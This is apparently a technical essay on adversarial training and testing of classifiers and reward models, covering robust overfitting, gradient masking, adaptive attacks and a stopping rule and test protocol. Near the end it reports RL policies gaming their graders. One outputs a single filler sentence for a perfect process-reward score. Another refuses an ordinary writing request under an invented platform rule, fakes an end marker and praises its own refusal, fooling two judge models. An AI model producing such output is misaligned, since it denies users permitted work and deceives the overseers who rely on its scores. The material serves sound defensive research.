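Developers often train ordinary image classifiers for as long as their compute budget allows, because accuracy on new images rarely falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that longer adversarial training can make a classifier less robust on new images. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD for 200 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes. Its robust error (the error rate on attacked test images) reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

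| Dataset and allowed change per pixel | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Ordinary error at the lowest point | Final ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose by about 7 to 8 points. A developer who chose a checkpoint by ordinary accuracy would therefore have chosen a less robust one. The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published robust model, and they fluctuated much more.

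The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on held-out data. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a leading newer method, against the same attack. TRADES also overfitted when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, and its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements on PGD training.

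Those comparisons used the test images to choose the checkpoint, which could make the results look better than they were. But when Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images instead, a smaller network's robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test images. Penalties on large weights and standard ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks overfitted too, though their best checkpoints were more robust. Only extra data clearly helped. Adding 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier, and stopping early, lowered the smaller network's robust error to 40.2%.

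### Catastrophic overfitting and overoptimization

Adversarial training can also fail when the training attack is too limited. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020, *Fast Is Better than Free*) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which takes much less computation than PGD. The classifier reached 85.2% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% against a 50-step PGD attack when each training attack started from the unaltered image. Starting from a random point in the norm ball raised accuracy against PGD to 44.0%, with 85.3% on unaltered images.

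Wong and colleagues suggested that training with one step from the unaltered image fails because the step moves each pixel by the full ε or not at all, so the classifier is never trained on the changes in between. Doubling the step size, which pushes pixels to the edge of the norm ball, also left the classifier with 0% robust accuracy, although its ordinary accuracy of 86.1% was the highest of all their one-step runs.

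The sudden drop to 0% robust accuracy is called catastrophic overfitting. It affects training images too, so a developer can catch it by running a stronger attack on one small training batch. Robust overfitting is more gradual, occurs under the same attack used in training, and shows up only on held-out data.

Early stopping in adversarial training can select a reward model checkpoint, but it doesn't determine when to stop RL. The policy can overoptimize against even the best possible checkpoint.

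A reward model could plausibly suffer from catastrophic overfitting if its training examples are too uniform. For example, if every padded response in training has 300 extra words, the reward model may learn to penalize that amount of padding but still reward 100 extra words. Developers should vary the strength and position of each exploit, and test with a stronger search for exploits than they used in training.

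### Why robustness needs more data

One explanation for robust overfitting is that a dataset can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified attacked training images almost perfectly. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% under attack.

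They then proved that such a gap can be unavoidable, using a simple model of the data. Each input has d values. Value i averages θᵢ in one class and −θᵢ in the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in both. The classes are labeled +1 and −1. A classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results into a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of the score w · x. As with Goodfellow's linear classifier, an attacker who can move every value by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

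Suppose there are 10,000 values, each θᵢ is +1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.5. The score on ordinary inputs then averages about 10,000 in the correct direction.

- With one training example, the score has a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong on ordinary inputs. But the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4. The attacker can therefore shift the score by about 20,000, and almost every attack succeeds.
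- With four training examples, some of the noise averages out and the weights shrink to about 2.2. The attacker can shift the score by about 10,800, and roughly 70% of attacks succeed.
- With ten training examples, the weights shrink to about 1.5 and the attacker can shift the score by only about 7,500. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.

The noise in the weights mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but not under attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a setting where one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows roughly with ε²√d. No learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log d.

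The right preprocessing can sometimes replace the extra data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every value is −1 or +1, much like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. Rounding the values before classification removes small changes, and the classifier then needs no more data for robustness than for accuracy. A developer could similarly strip headings and bold type from responses before scoring them. This would remove exploits that rely on that formatting without any adversarial pairs, but the reward model could no longer reward formatting that helps readers.

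Preference data have no obvious equivalent of d, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many comparisons a reward model needs. The formula does suggest that accuracy on ordinary comparisons will level off before robustness does, as accuracy did on house numbers in Schmidt's experiments. A flat accuracy curve is therefore not a good reason to stop collecting data.

### Generated data

If a shortage of data causes robust overfitting, more data should remove it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by mixing generated images into adversarial training while keeping the number of images per pass constant. The images came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack.

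| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.66% | 46.47% | 9.19 points |
| 100,000 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 4.90 points |
| 200,000 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 1.37 points |
| 500,000 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 0.16 points |
| 50 million | 65.35% | 65.23% | 0.12 points |

Robust overfitting almost disappeared at 500,000 images, ten times the size of the original training set, and longer training then became useful. With 20 million generated images, final robust accuracy rose from 64.8% after 400 passes to 68.4% after 2,400. Without generated images, a 400-pass run peaked at pass 86. The best time to stop therefore depends on the amount of data, so a developer can't copy a number of training steps from another project.

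The quality of the images also mattered. Wang and colleagues made one set of a million images with a crude five-step version of the generator and another with 20 steps. Robust accuracy against a stronger set of attacks was 57.8% with the five-step images and 63.4% with the 20-step images.

Generated responses don't come with labels, unlike generated images, which are produced for a requested class. Tamber's edits partly solve this, since a developer can make a new random edit every time a response appears in training. A developer could also use an existing reward model to label new ordinary pairs, much as an ordinary classifier labeled Rice's extra images. The new reward model would then copy the old one's biases, so if the old model already rewards length, these pairs wouldn't help against exploits such as padding.

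### When a little adversarial training is worse than none

With very few examples, adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to the attack it trains on. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks that hide some of the information about the correct class. In one experiment, a classifier had to tell water birds from land birds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training raised the classifier's error under attack with fewer than 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attacker blurred the bird instead, adversarial training reduced robustness with 20 images but improved it with 50.

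To explain this, Clarysse and colleagues split robust error into two parts. A classifier fails if it is wrong about the original image or if the attack changes its answer, so

robust error ≤ ordinary error + susceptibility

where susceptibility is the share of images on which an attack changes the answer. With 20 images, adversarial training slightly reduced susceptibility but increased ordinary error by more.

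They proved that this happens in a linear example with fewer training examples than features. One feature equals +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the class, and all the others are noise. The attacker can move the informative feature toward the other class by up to ε. Training on these attacks shrinks the gap between the classes on that feature from r to r − 2ε, and the feature's weight relative to the noise features shrinks in proportion. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the relative weight falls to a quarter of what ordinary training gives. The classifier can still fit a small training set by using the noise, but the noise doesn't help on new data.

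Early stopping didn't solve the problem, and searching more thoroughly for attacks during training made it worse. Research on catastrophic overfitting suggests the opposite, that a more thorough search should help.

For reward models, the risk is probably greatest with exploits that imitate real signs of quality, such as invented citations. A few dozen pairs in which the response with citations loses could make the reward model give lower scores to all responses with citations. A developer should add pairs in which accurate citations win, and measure both parts of the error: how often the reward model ranks a pair wrongly before the exploit is added, and how often the exploit reverses a correct ranking. The training is doing harm if it raises the first rate by more than it lowers the second.

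### What more scale can achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set a new record of 73.71% the following year, using 500 million training samples. They also estimated how much further the same methods could go by fitting the loss of many trained networks to

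L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited scale. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with perfect generated images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as training the record model.

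Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model. Bartoldson and colleagues judged from these answers that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score would require giving some images labels that no longer fit.

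The constants fitted to classifiers won't apply to reward models, but two broader predictions might. Each further gain in robustness should take more data and computation than the last, and some apparent failures will turn out to be labeling errors. The effect of reward model size is less clear, because larger models did better in Gao's RL experiments but the larger of two models did worse under Tamber's attacks.

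Bartoldson and colleagues also found that developers should increase model size and the amount of data at about the same rate when the generated images are good. The previous record model was too large for its dataset, and a network less than a third of its size scored about a point higher with the same training compute. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with more varied data than with a larger reward model.

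### Why more pairs hurt Adv-RM

Adv-RM trains a policy to find exploits in a reward model, then adds the resulting adversarial pairs to the preference data. Bukharin and colleagues varied the number of pairs and measured the quality of the policies they then trained. Only about 1,000 pairs gave the best result, and adding more made the policies worse. The researchers suspected that the pairs were too similar to each other, so adding many of them led to overfitting. Two rounds of attack and retraining worked best, with little to gain from a third.

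This resembles robust overfitting, but Rice's CIFAR-10 classifier trained on every image about 100 times before its robust error started to rise. Each Adv-RM reward model made only one pass through its data, so it had less opportunity to memorize individual pairs. It could still overfit if the attacks were too similar. If 5,000 attacks used only 50 different tricks, the reward model would train on each trick about 100 times in a single pass.

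The extra pairs might instead have skewed the training data. Added to 10,000 ordinary comparisons, 1,000 adversarial pairs would make up 9% of the total, while 5,000 would make up a third. The reward model might then learn to reject anything that resembles an exploit and become less sensitive to differences between reasonable answers.

A learning curve could distinguish these explanations. The developer would train one reward model on 5,000 adversarial pairs and test each checkpoint on new attacks of the same kind, using prompts that were not in the training data.

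- Robust overfitting predicts that the success rate of the new attacks will fall and then rise, while the reward model keeps improving on the training pairs. Stopping earlier or using more varied attacks should help.
- A skewed mix predicts that the success rate of the new attacks will keep falling while the ranking of ordinary responses gets worse. Giving the adversarial pairs less weight in the loss should help.

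If neither pattern appears, wrong labels are another possible cause. The published experiment can't settle the question because it compares finished policies, not reward model checkpoints.

Two of Bukharin and colleagues' other choices could have hidden robust overfitting. They selected reward model checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which measure ordinary accuracy, and in Rice's experiments ordinary accuracy often improved while robustness declined. They also ended the rounds when their own attack stopped working, which shows resistance only to that attack. Wong's classifiers resisted the one-step attack they were trained on but had 0% accuracy against PGD.

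### A stopping rule

A better rule is to choose the checkpoint using exploits from an attack that played no part in training.

1. Set aside two families of exploits before training starts, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test. Testing on the family that guided the choice would make the result look slightly too good.
2. Make the first family with a different method from the training attacks. If training uses Adv-RM and random edits, for instance, a language model could add unsupported claims to good answers. The labels then require little human work, though people should still check a sample.
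3. Run this attack again at every checkpoint. Old exploits show only whether the reward model has learned to reject those particular responses. A simple version writes eight flawed answers to each prompt and succeeds if any of them outscores the good answer.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest success rate, as long as accuracy on ordinary pairs hasn't dropped by more than a limit set in advance, such as 2 points.

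The repeated attack can be weaker than the strongest one available. Running AutoAttack on the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench takes about 115 and 177 hours, according to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*. For their scaling laws, Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack, which takes far less computation and usually gives a robust accuracy only about a point higher than AutoAttack does. A developer can likewise use a weaker attack for the repeated tests and save the strongest one for the chosen checkpoint.

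Suppose a reward model is 71.0% accurate on ordinary pairs before hardening. The developer then trains a hardened version and measures attack success on 500 held-out prompts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Training step | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Training attack, training prompts | Training attack, new prompts | Held-out attack, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.0% | 61% | 63% | 58% |
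| 200 | 69.5% | 34% | 38% | 41% |
| 300 | 70.4% | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| 400 | 70.9% | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| 500 | 71.2% | 2% | 24% | 42% |

The held-out attack succeeds 30% of the time at step 300 and 42% at step 500. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy, or only at the training attack on training prompts, would still choose step 500. Between steps 400 and 500, the training attack's success rate rises on new prompts while falling on training prompts, which is the pattern of robust overfitting.

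The choice between steps 300 and 400 is less certain. The held-out attack succeeds on 150 prompts at step 300 and on 165 at step 400. Suppose that between those steps the attack starts working on 40 prompts and stops working on 25. The net change of 15 would have a standard error of about √(40 + 25), or 8, so it could be due to chance. Step 300 is still the sensible choice because it has the lowest measured success rate, and its ordinary accuracy is only 0.6 points below the original model's.

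The same measurements help the developer decide whether to run another round. If the held-out success rate fell clearly during the last round, another one is probably worthwhile. If the training attack no longer works on new prompts but the held-out attack still does, the next round should use a different kind of attack. If people find that most of the remaining "successful" attacks are good responses, the developer should stop, because training on them would teach the reward model to penalize good answers.

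## Testing a hardened reward model with adaptive attacks

The stopping rule uses a fairly weak attack to choose a checkpoint, so the chosen reward model still needs a harder test. Classifier research predicts that a developer's own test will usually be too easy. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers broke about thirty published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Most of those defenses had done well in their developers' experiments.

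### Detectors that caught only familiar attacks

Some defenses try to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten such detectors from seven papers and broke all ten. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know a detector existed. The others failed once the attacker chose a loss function suited to the detector.

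*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why this happens. One detector added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the noise changed the class scores by an unusual amount. It caught two kinds of standard attack for different reasons. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong class, so noise reduces that confidence a lot. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the class boundary, where noise easily changes the answer.

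Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by copying an ordinary image. They took an unaltered image xₜ from another class and searched for an altered image x′, within the allowed distance of the original, that minimized

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

where z is the vector of class scores. The altered image then looked normal to the detector because its scores matched those of a normal image. The detector's developers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and two versions of the detector caught only 17% and 10% of the images. When the attack also averaged its objective over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

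### A defense that hid its gradients

Other defenses failed because of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one conference that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The two defenses that held up used adversarial training, and Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

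A defense called k-Winners-Take-All, which Tramèr and colleagues broke two years later, masked its gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. For example, if k is 2 and a layer produces the values 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, the layer passes on only 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the second unit's output drops from 2.01 to 0 and the third unit's jumps from 0 to 2.02. Later layers then receive a very different pattern, so the class scores jump too. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because it is computed as if the layer always kept the same units.

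The loss therefore resembles a staircase. The gradient is close to useless on each step, but the staircase still rises overall in some directions, and an attacker can find them by comparing points several steps apart. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around an image from 20,000 random perturbations, moved the image uphill, and repeated this 100 times. The defense's developers had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

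The second result means the defense had made adversarial training ineffective. The training attack followed the useless gradients and rarely found good adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Athalye and colleagues had seen something similar in a defense that re-encoded pixel values. Combined with adversarial training, that defense seemed to have 80% accuracy under attack, but a better attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

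A reward model with masked gradients could likewise pass a gradient-based test such as HotFlip and then fail in RL.

### Why the developers' own adaptive tests failed

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers that tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke every one, even though the developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses were no more robust than the baseline model. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

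Some developers had reused an attack that broke an older defense without adapting it to their own. Others stopped their attacks too early, as in the tests of k-Winners-Take-All, which used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Those tests also relied on attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. If exploits from an open reward model fail on a private one, that is therefore only weak evidence that the private model is robust.

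The most serious mistake was optimizing the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can miss adversarial examples.

Adv-RM's objective is inconsistent in this sense because it steers the attacker away from exploits that fool both of its reward models. Bukharin and colleagues stopped hardening when this attack no longer worked, but its failure doesn't show whether the two models share errors. Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard text attacks.

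Breaking a defense may not take long. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) records one attack keystroke by keystroke, from the first look at the code to the final break. The attack took two and a half hours, which the paper describes as fairly typical. In 2025, researchers again used adaptive attacks to break many published defenses, this time for language models.

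### Testing rules from classifier research

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients and not because the model is robust. Each has a rough equivalent for reward models.

| Warning sign in a classifier | Possible equivalent in a reward model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks work better than iterative ones | A single edit raises the score more than a long search does |
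| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Random edits or RL find exploits that HotFlip misses |
| An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails | A search that may write any text can't reach a high score |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Best-of-n sampling finds exploits that a trained attacker misses |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success | Allowing more added tokens doesn't raise the score |

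The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defense works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the list of these signs as a conclusive test, although some defenses mask gradients without showing the usual signs.

Athalye and colleagues also recommended running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a reward model on 40 of 100 prompts, with 10 prompts in common. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both on each prompt succeeds on 70%.

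Croce and Hein (2020) turned this rule into AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with the FAB attack and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. All settings are fixed in advance, so a developer can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. The variety helps because some attacks fail dramatically on particular classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well in the paper's experiments. RobustBench has used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

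A fixed set of attacks is only a minimum. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy measured under any known attack, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for a specific defense. Once a developer changes the defense in response to a test, the tester has to redesign the attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to a test set, which stops being a fair test once a developer has used it to make decisions.

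### Small attack budgets make models look robust

Tamber and colleagues measured how much a test result can depend on the attacker's budget. They trained a search model to resist small text edits, such as swapped characters, then attacked it with the same kind of edit. At each step, the attack kept the most promising versions of a text and tried new edits on each.

| Search model | Small budget: 8 texts, 8 edits each, up to 128 steps | Large budget: 16 texts, 16 edits each, up to 512 steps |
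|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training seems to stop nearly nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks at the small budget, but only about a fifth at the large one. The large budget allows 131,072 edited texts per attack, 16 times as many as the small one but still well below the half million responses that a moderate RL run might score.

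This experiment didn't include reward models, but Tamber and colleagues used the large budget to attack those too. Attacks using small edits took an average of 98 steps (about 25,000 scored texts) against their ordinary reward model and 276 steps (about 71,000) against the model with combined adversarial training. The true averages are higher, because each failed attack is counted as only 512 steps. Half a million scores would be enough for about 20 attacks on the ordinary model or seven on the hardened one, though RL can also reuse one exploit on many prompts.

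### Three tests of process reward models

Even a large budget doesn't help if the attack can't make the changes that a policy can. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used static edits, a gradient attack and RL to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. They tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with 7 billion. Skywork estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, so the last step's score is used for the whole solution. Qwen checks each step for mistakes, so the lowest step score is used instead.

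For the static test, GPT-4o edited existing solutions or the questions they answered. Some edits kept the meaning and should not have changed the score, while others should have lowered it. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
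| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Replace the question with another one | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Wording did not affect either model's scores, and Qwen was better at detecting most of the errors. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalizes replaced questions and Qwen mostly doesn't, but these averages suggest the opposite.

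The gradient attack added at most 100 tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The tokens were optimized to raise the average score and then tested on eight solutions from AIME 2025. They went after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen, because tokens after a wrong step can't affect that step's score.

The small Skywork model failed badly, with its average score rising from 0.24 to 0.95 on the first set of solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the second. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Qwen therefore looked the most robust of the three.

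RL gave a different result. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems, once against the small Skywork model and once against Qwen.

| Reward model | Score after gradient attack | Score after RL | Accuracy during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.95 | Above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Skywork 7B | 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

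Against Qwen, the policy learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so a model that checks only for errors gives it a perfect score. The static test may have already shown signs of this weakness. Removing the question barely changed Qwen's scores, which suggests that a response could score well without addressing the problem.

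Against Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues tested how much style raised the score by rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 after RL, then fell to 0.472 after rephrasing, which removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since almost all of the answers were still wrong.

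The policy could initially solve almost none of these problems, so RL had few correct solutions to reinforce. On easier problems, the same reward models might have improved the policy's accuracy before it found an exploit.

### Was the gradient attack too weak?

Qwen's results have some of the warning signs of a weak attack. The optimizer was meant to raise the score, but the score ended up lower than with no added tokens. Harmless filler would probably have done better, since making solutions wordier changed Qwen's scores by only 0.01 on average. More tokens didn't reliably help on the larger Skywork model either, where 50 tokens reached 0.352 and 100 reached 0.346. The attack also used a single random seed and only eight solutions. Before the attack, Qwen's average score was 0.66 on the first eight solutions and 0.29 on the second eight, so the results could depend heavily on which solutions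 were used.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen resisted because its score is the minimum over all steps, so raising one step's score can lower another's. The attack's failure may reflect a difficulty in optimizing the score more than robustness. If three steps score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.45, the gradient depends only on the third. Raising that score may lower the second, and the attack can go back and forth between them without making progress. A tester could replace the minimum with a smooth approximation so that every step affects the gradient, restart from several random seeds, and add a search that doesn't use gradients.

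A stronger search of this kind would still have missed what RL found, because the attack had to keep the flawed solution, and the wrong step in that solution kept the minimum score low. The RL policy could leave the solution out. Adding tokens to a given text is closer to a norm-bounded attack than to RL, so part of Qwen's apparent robustness came from the limits on the attacker.

### Similar agreement, different results in RL

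Accuracy on fixed examples can be just as misleading. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from HARVE's) compared two kinds of judge, meaning language models that grade responses and serve as reward models. A non-reasoning judge immediately outputs a score from 0 to 9, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. A larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, provided both the gold reward and the scores used to train the judges.

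The team measured how well each judge's scores agreed with the gold scores on 738 examples, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect agreement). They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges.

| Judge | Agreement with gold scores | Policies' gold scores late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold model | 89.7 | Low |
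| 4B, reasoning, trained with RL only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement produced policies with low gold scores, while a judge with agreement almost four points lower produced policies with high gold scores. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on fixed examples could easily have picked one that fails in RL.

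The policy exploited the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge at every KL penalty weight the team tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. This is less surprising given that an exploit the starting policy produces one time in a million needs a score advantage of only 14β to dominate the optimal policy, where β is the penalty weight. At a β of 0.1, that is 1.4 points on the judge's scale from 0 to 9. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the scores before applying the penalty.

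### A policy that fooled the gold reward

Liu and colleagues read the responses of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it was fooling the gold model too. The high gold scores in the last two rows therefore do not show that reasoning judges solve the problem.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, saying the platform's rules didn't allow it to write text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and decided on the top score of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 responses the researchers read.

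The grading instructions for gpt-oss-120b already required very low scores for responses written to manipulate the grader. The exploit kept working even after the researchers rewrote the instructions several times and added rules against it.

It also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compares two responses, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. Its responses included made-up requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request.

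Experiments like Gao's, in which a larger model supplies the gold reward, are therefore less reliable than they look. A rising gold score can mean that the policy is improving or that it has learned to exploit both the reward model and the gold model. The risk of joint exploitation is probably greatest when the reward model learns from the gold model's reasoning, because it may learn the same blind spots. Policies trained against the judges that hadn't imitated this reasoning got low gold scores, so their exploits were visible.

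A second judge helps only if it has different weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may be one reason the exploit worked on both. The exploit also depended on the policy, since two other policies with different starting models scored lower on the benchmark. Much of the evidence that Adv-RM and Tamber's edits improve RL comes from language model judges. That evidence would be more convincing if people had read a sample of the responses.

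### A test protocol

A developer can combine these lessons into a test of the final reward model, preferably run by people who didn't build it.

1. **State the claim and the threat model.** Name the reference policy, the prompts, the KL limit or penalty, and the number of responses that the policy may score. A testable claim might be: "In three RL runs of 500,000 scored responses each, people never prefer the reference policy's answers to the trained policy's more than half the time." Give the testers the weights, the training data and a description of the hardening method.
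2. **Check each attack on the original reward model.** If an attack can't break the model before hardening, its failure afterward means little. The gradient attack on Qwen would have failed this check.
3. **Use attacks that work in different ways.** Include random edits, a gradient-guided search, best-of-n sampling, an attacker trained with RL, and the family of exploits kept out of training. Design at least one attack around the hardening method itself. If the developer trained the model to penalize invented citations, for example, try invented quotations. Count a prompt as broken if any attack succeeds on it.
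4. **Increase the budget until the success rate levels off.** Report the whole curve, because a single budget can make a weak model look strong. If an attack fails on all 300 prompts, its true success rate on similar prompts could still be about 1%.
5. **Run RL with the planned KL penalty and again without one.** The first run tests the planned use. The second should continue well past the planned length, to see how much further the policy can go before it finds an exploit. A failure only in the second run isn't a reason to reject the reward model, but it tells the developer what to watch for. Repeat both with several random seeds and, if possible, more than one starting policy.
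6. **Have people read the highest-scoring responses.** Do this at several checkpoints, and whenever the score suddenly starts rising faster. The gold score of Liu's policy rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much more quickly. If an exploit appears in 10% of the top responses, reading 30 of them gives a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Use language model judges to choose what people read, not to replace them.
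7. **Report what a successful attack costs.** A success rate near 100% can hide real progress if each attack has become much more expensive.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured a classifier's robustness by how long people took to find its mistakes. They trained the classifier to detect when a continuation of a story described someone being injured, then paid people to find injuries that it missed. People could still fool the classifier after adversarial training, but finding a missed injury took them roughly twice as long. The time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that suggested edits and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

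A defense that only delays an exploit can still protect an RL run, because the developer decides when the run ends. If a policy needs two million scored responses to find an exploit, a run of 500,000 will probably finish first. Athalye and colleagues would object that a defense isn't more robust just because attacks on it take longer, which is right for an attacker with unlimited time. The delay has to be measured in units that limit the policy, such as scored responses or nats of KL divergence. Making a gradient attack ten times slower gives no protection in RL. A developer who later plans a run of two million responses needs to repeat the test at that length.

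## Running RL against a hardened reward model

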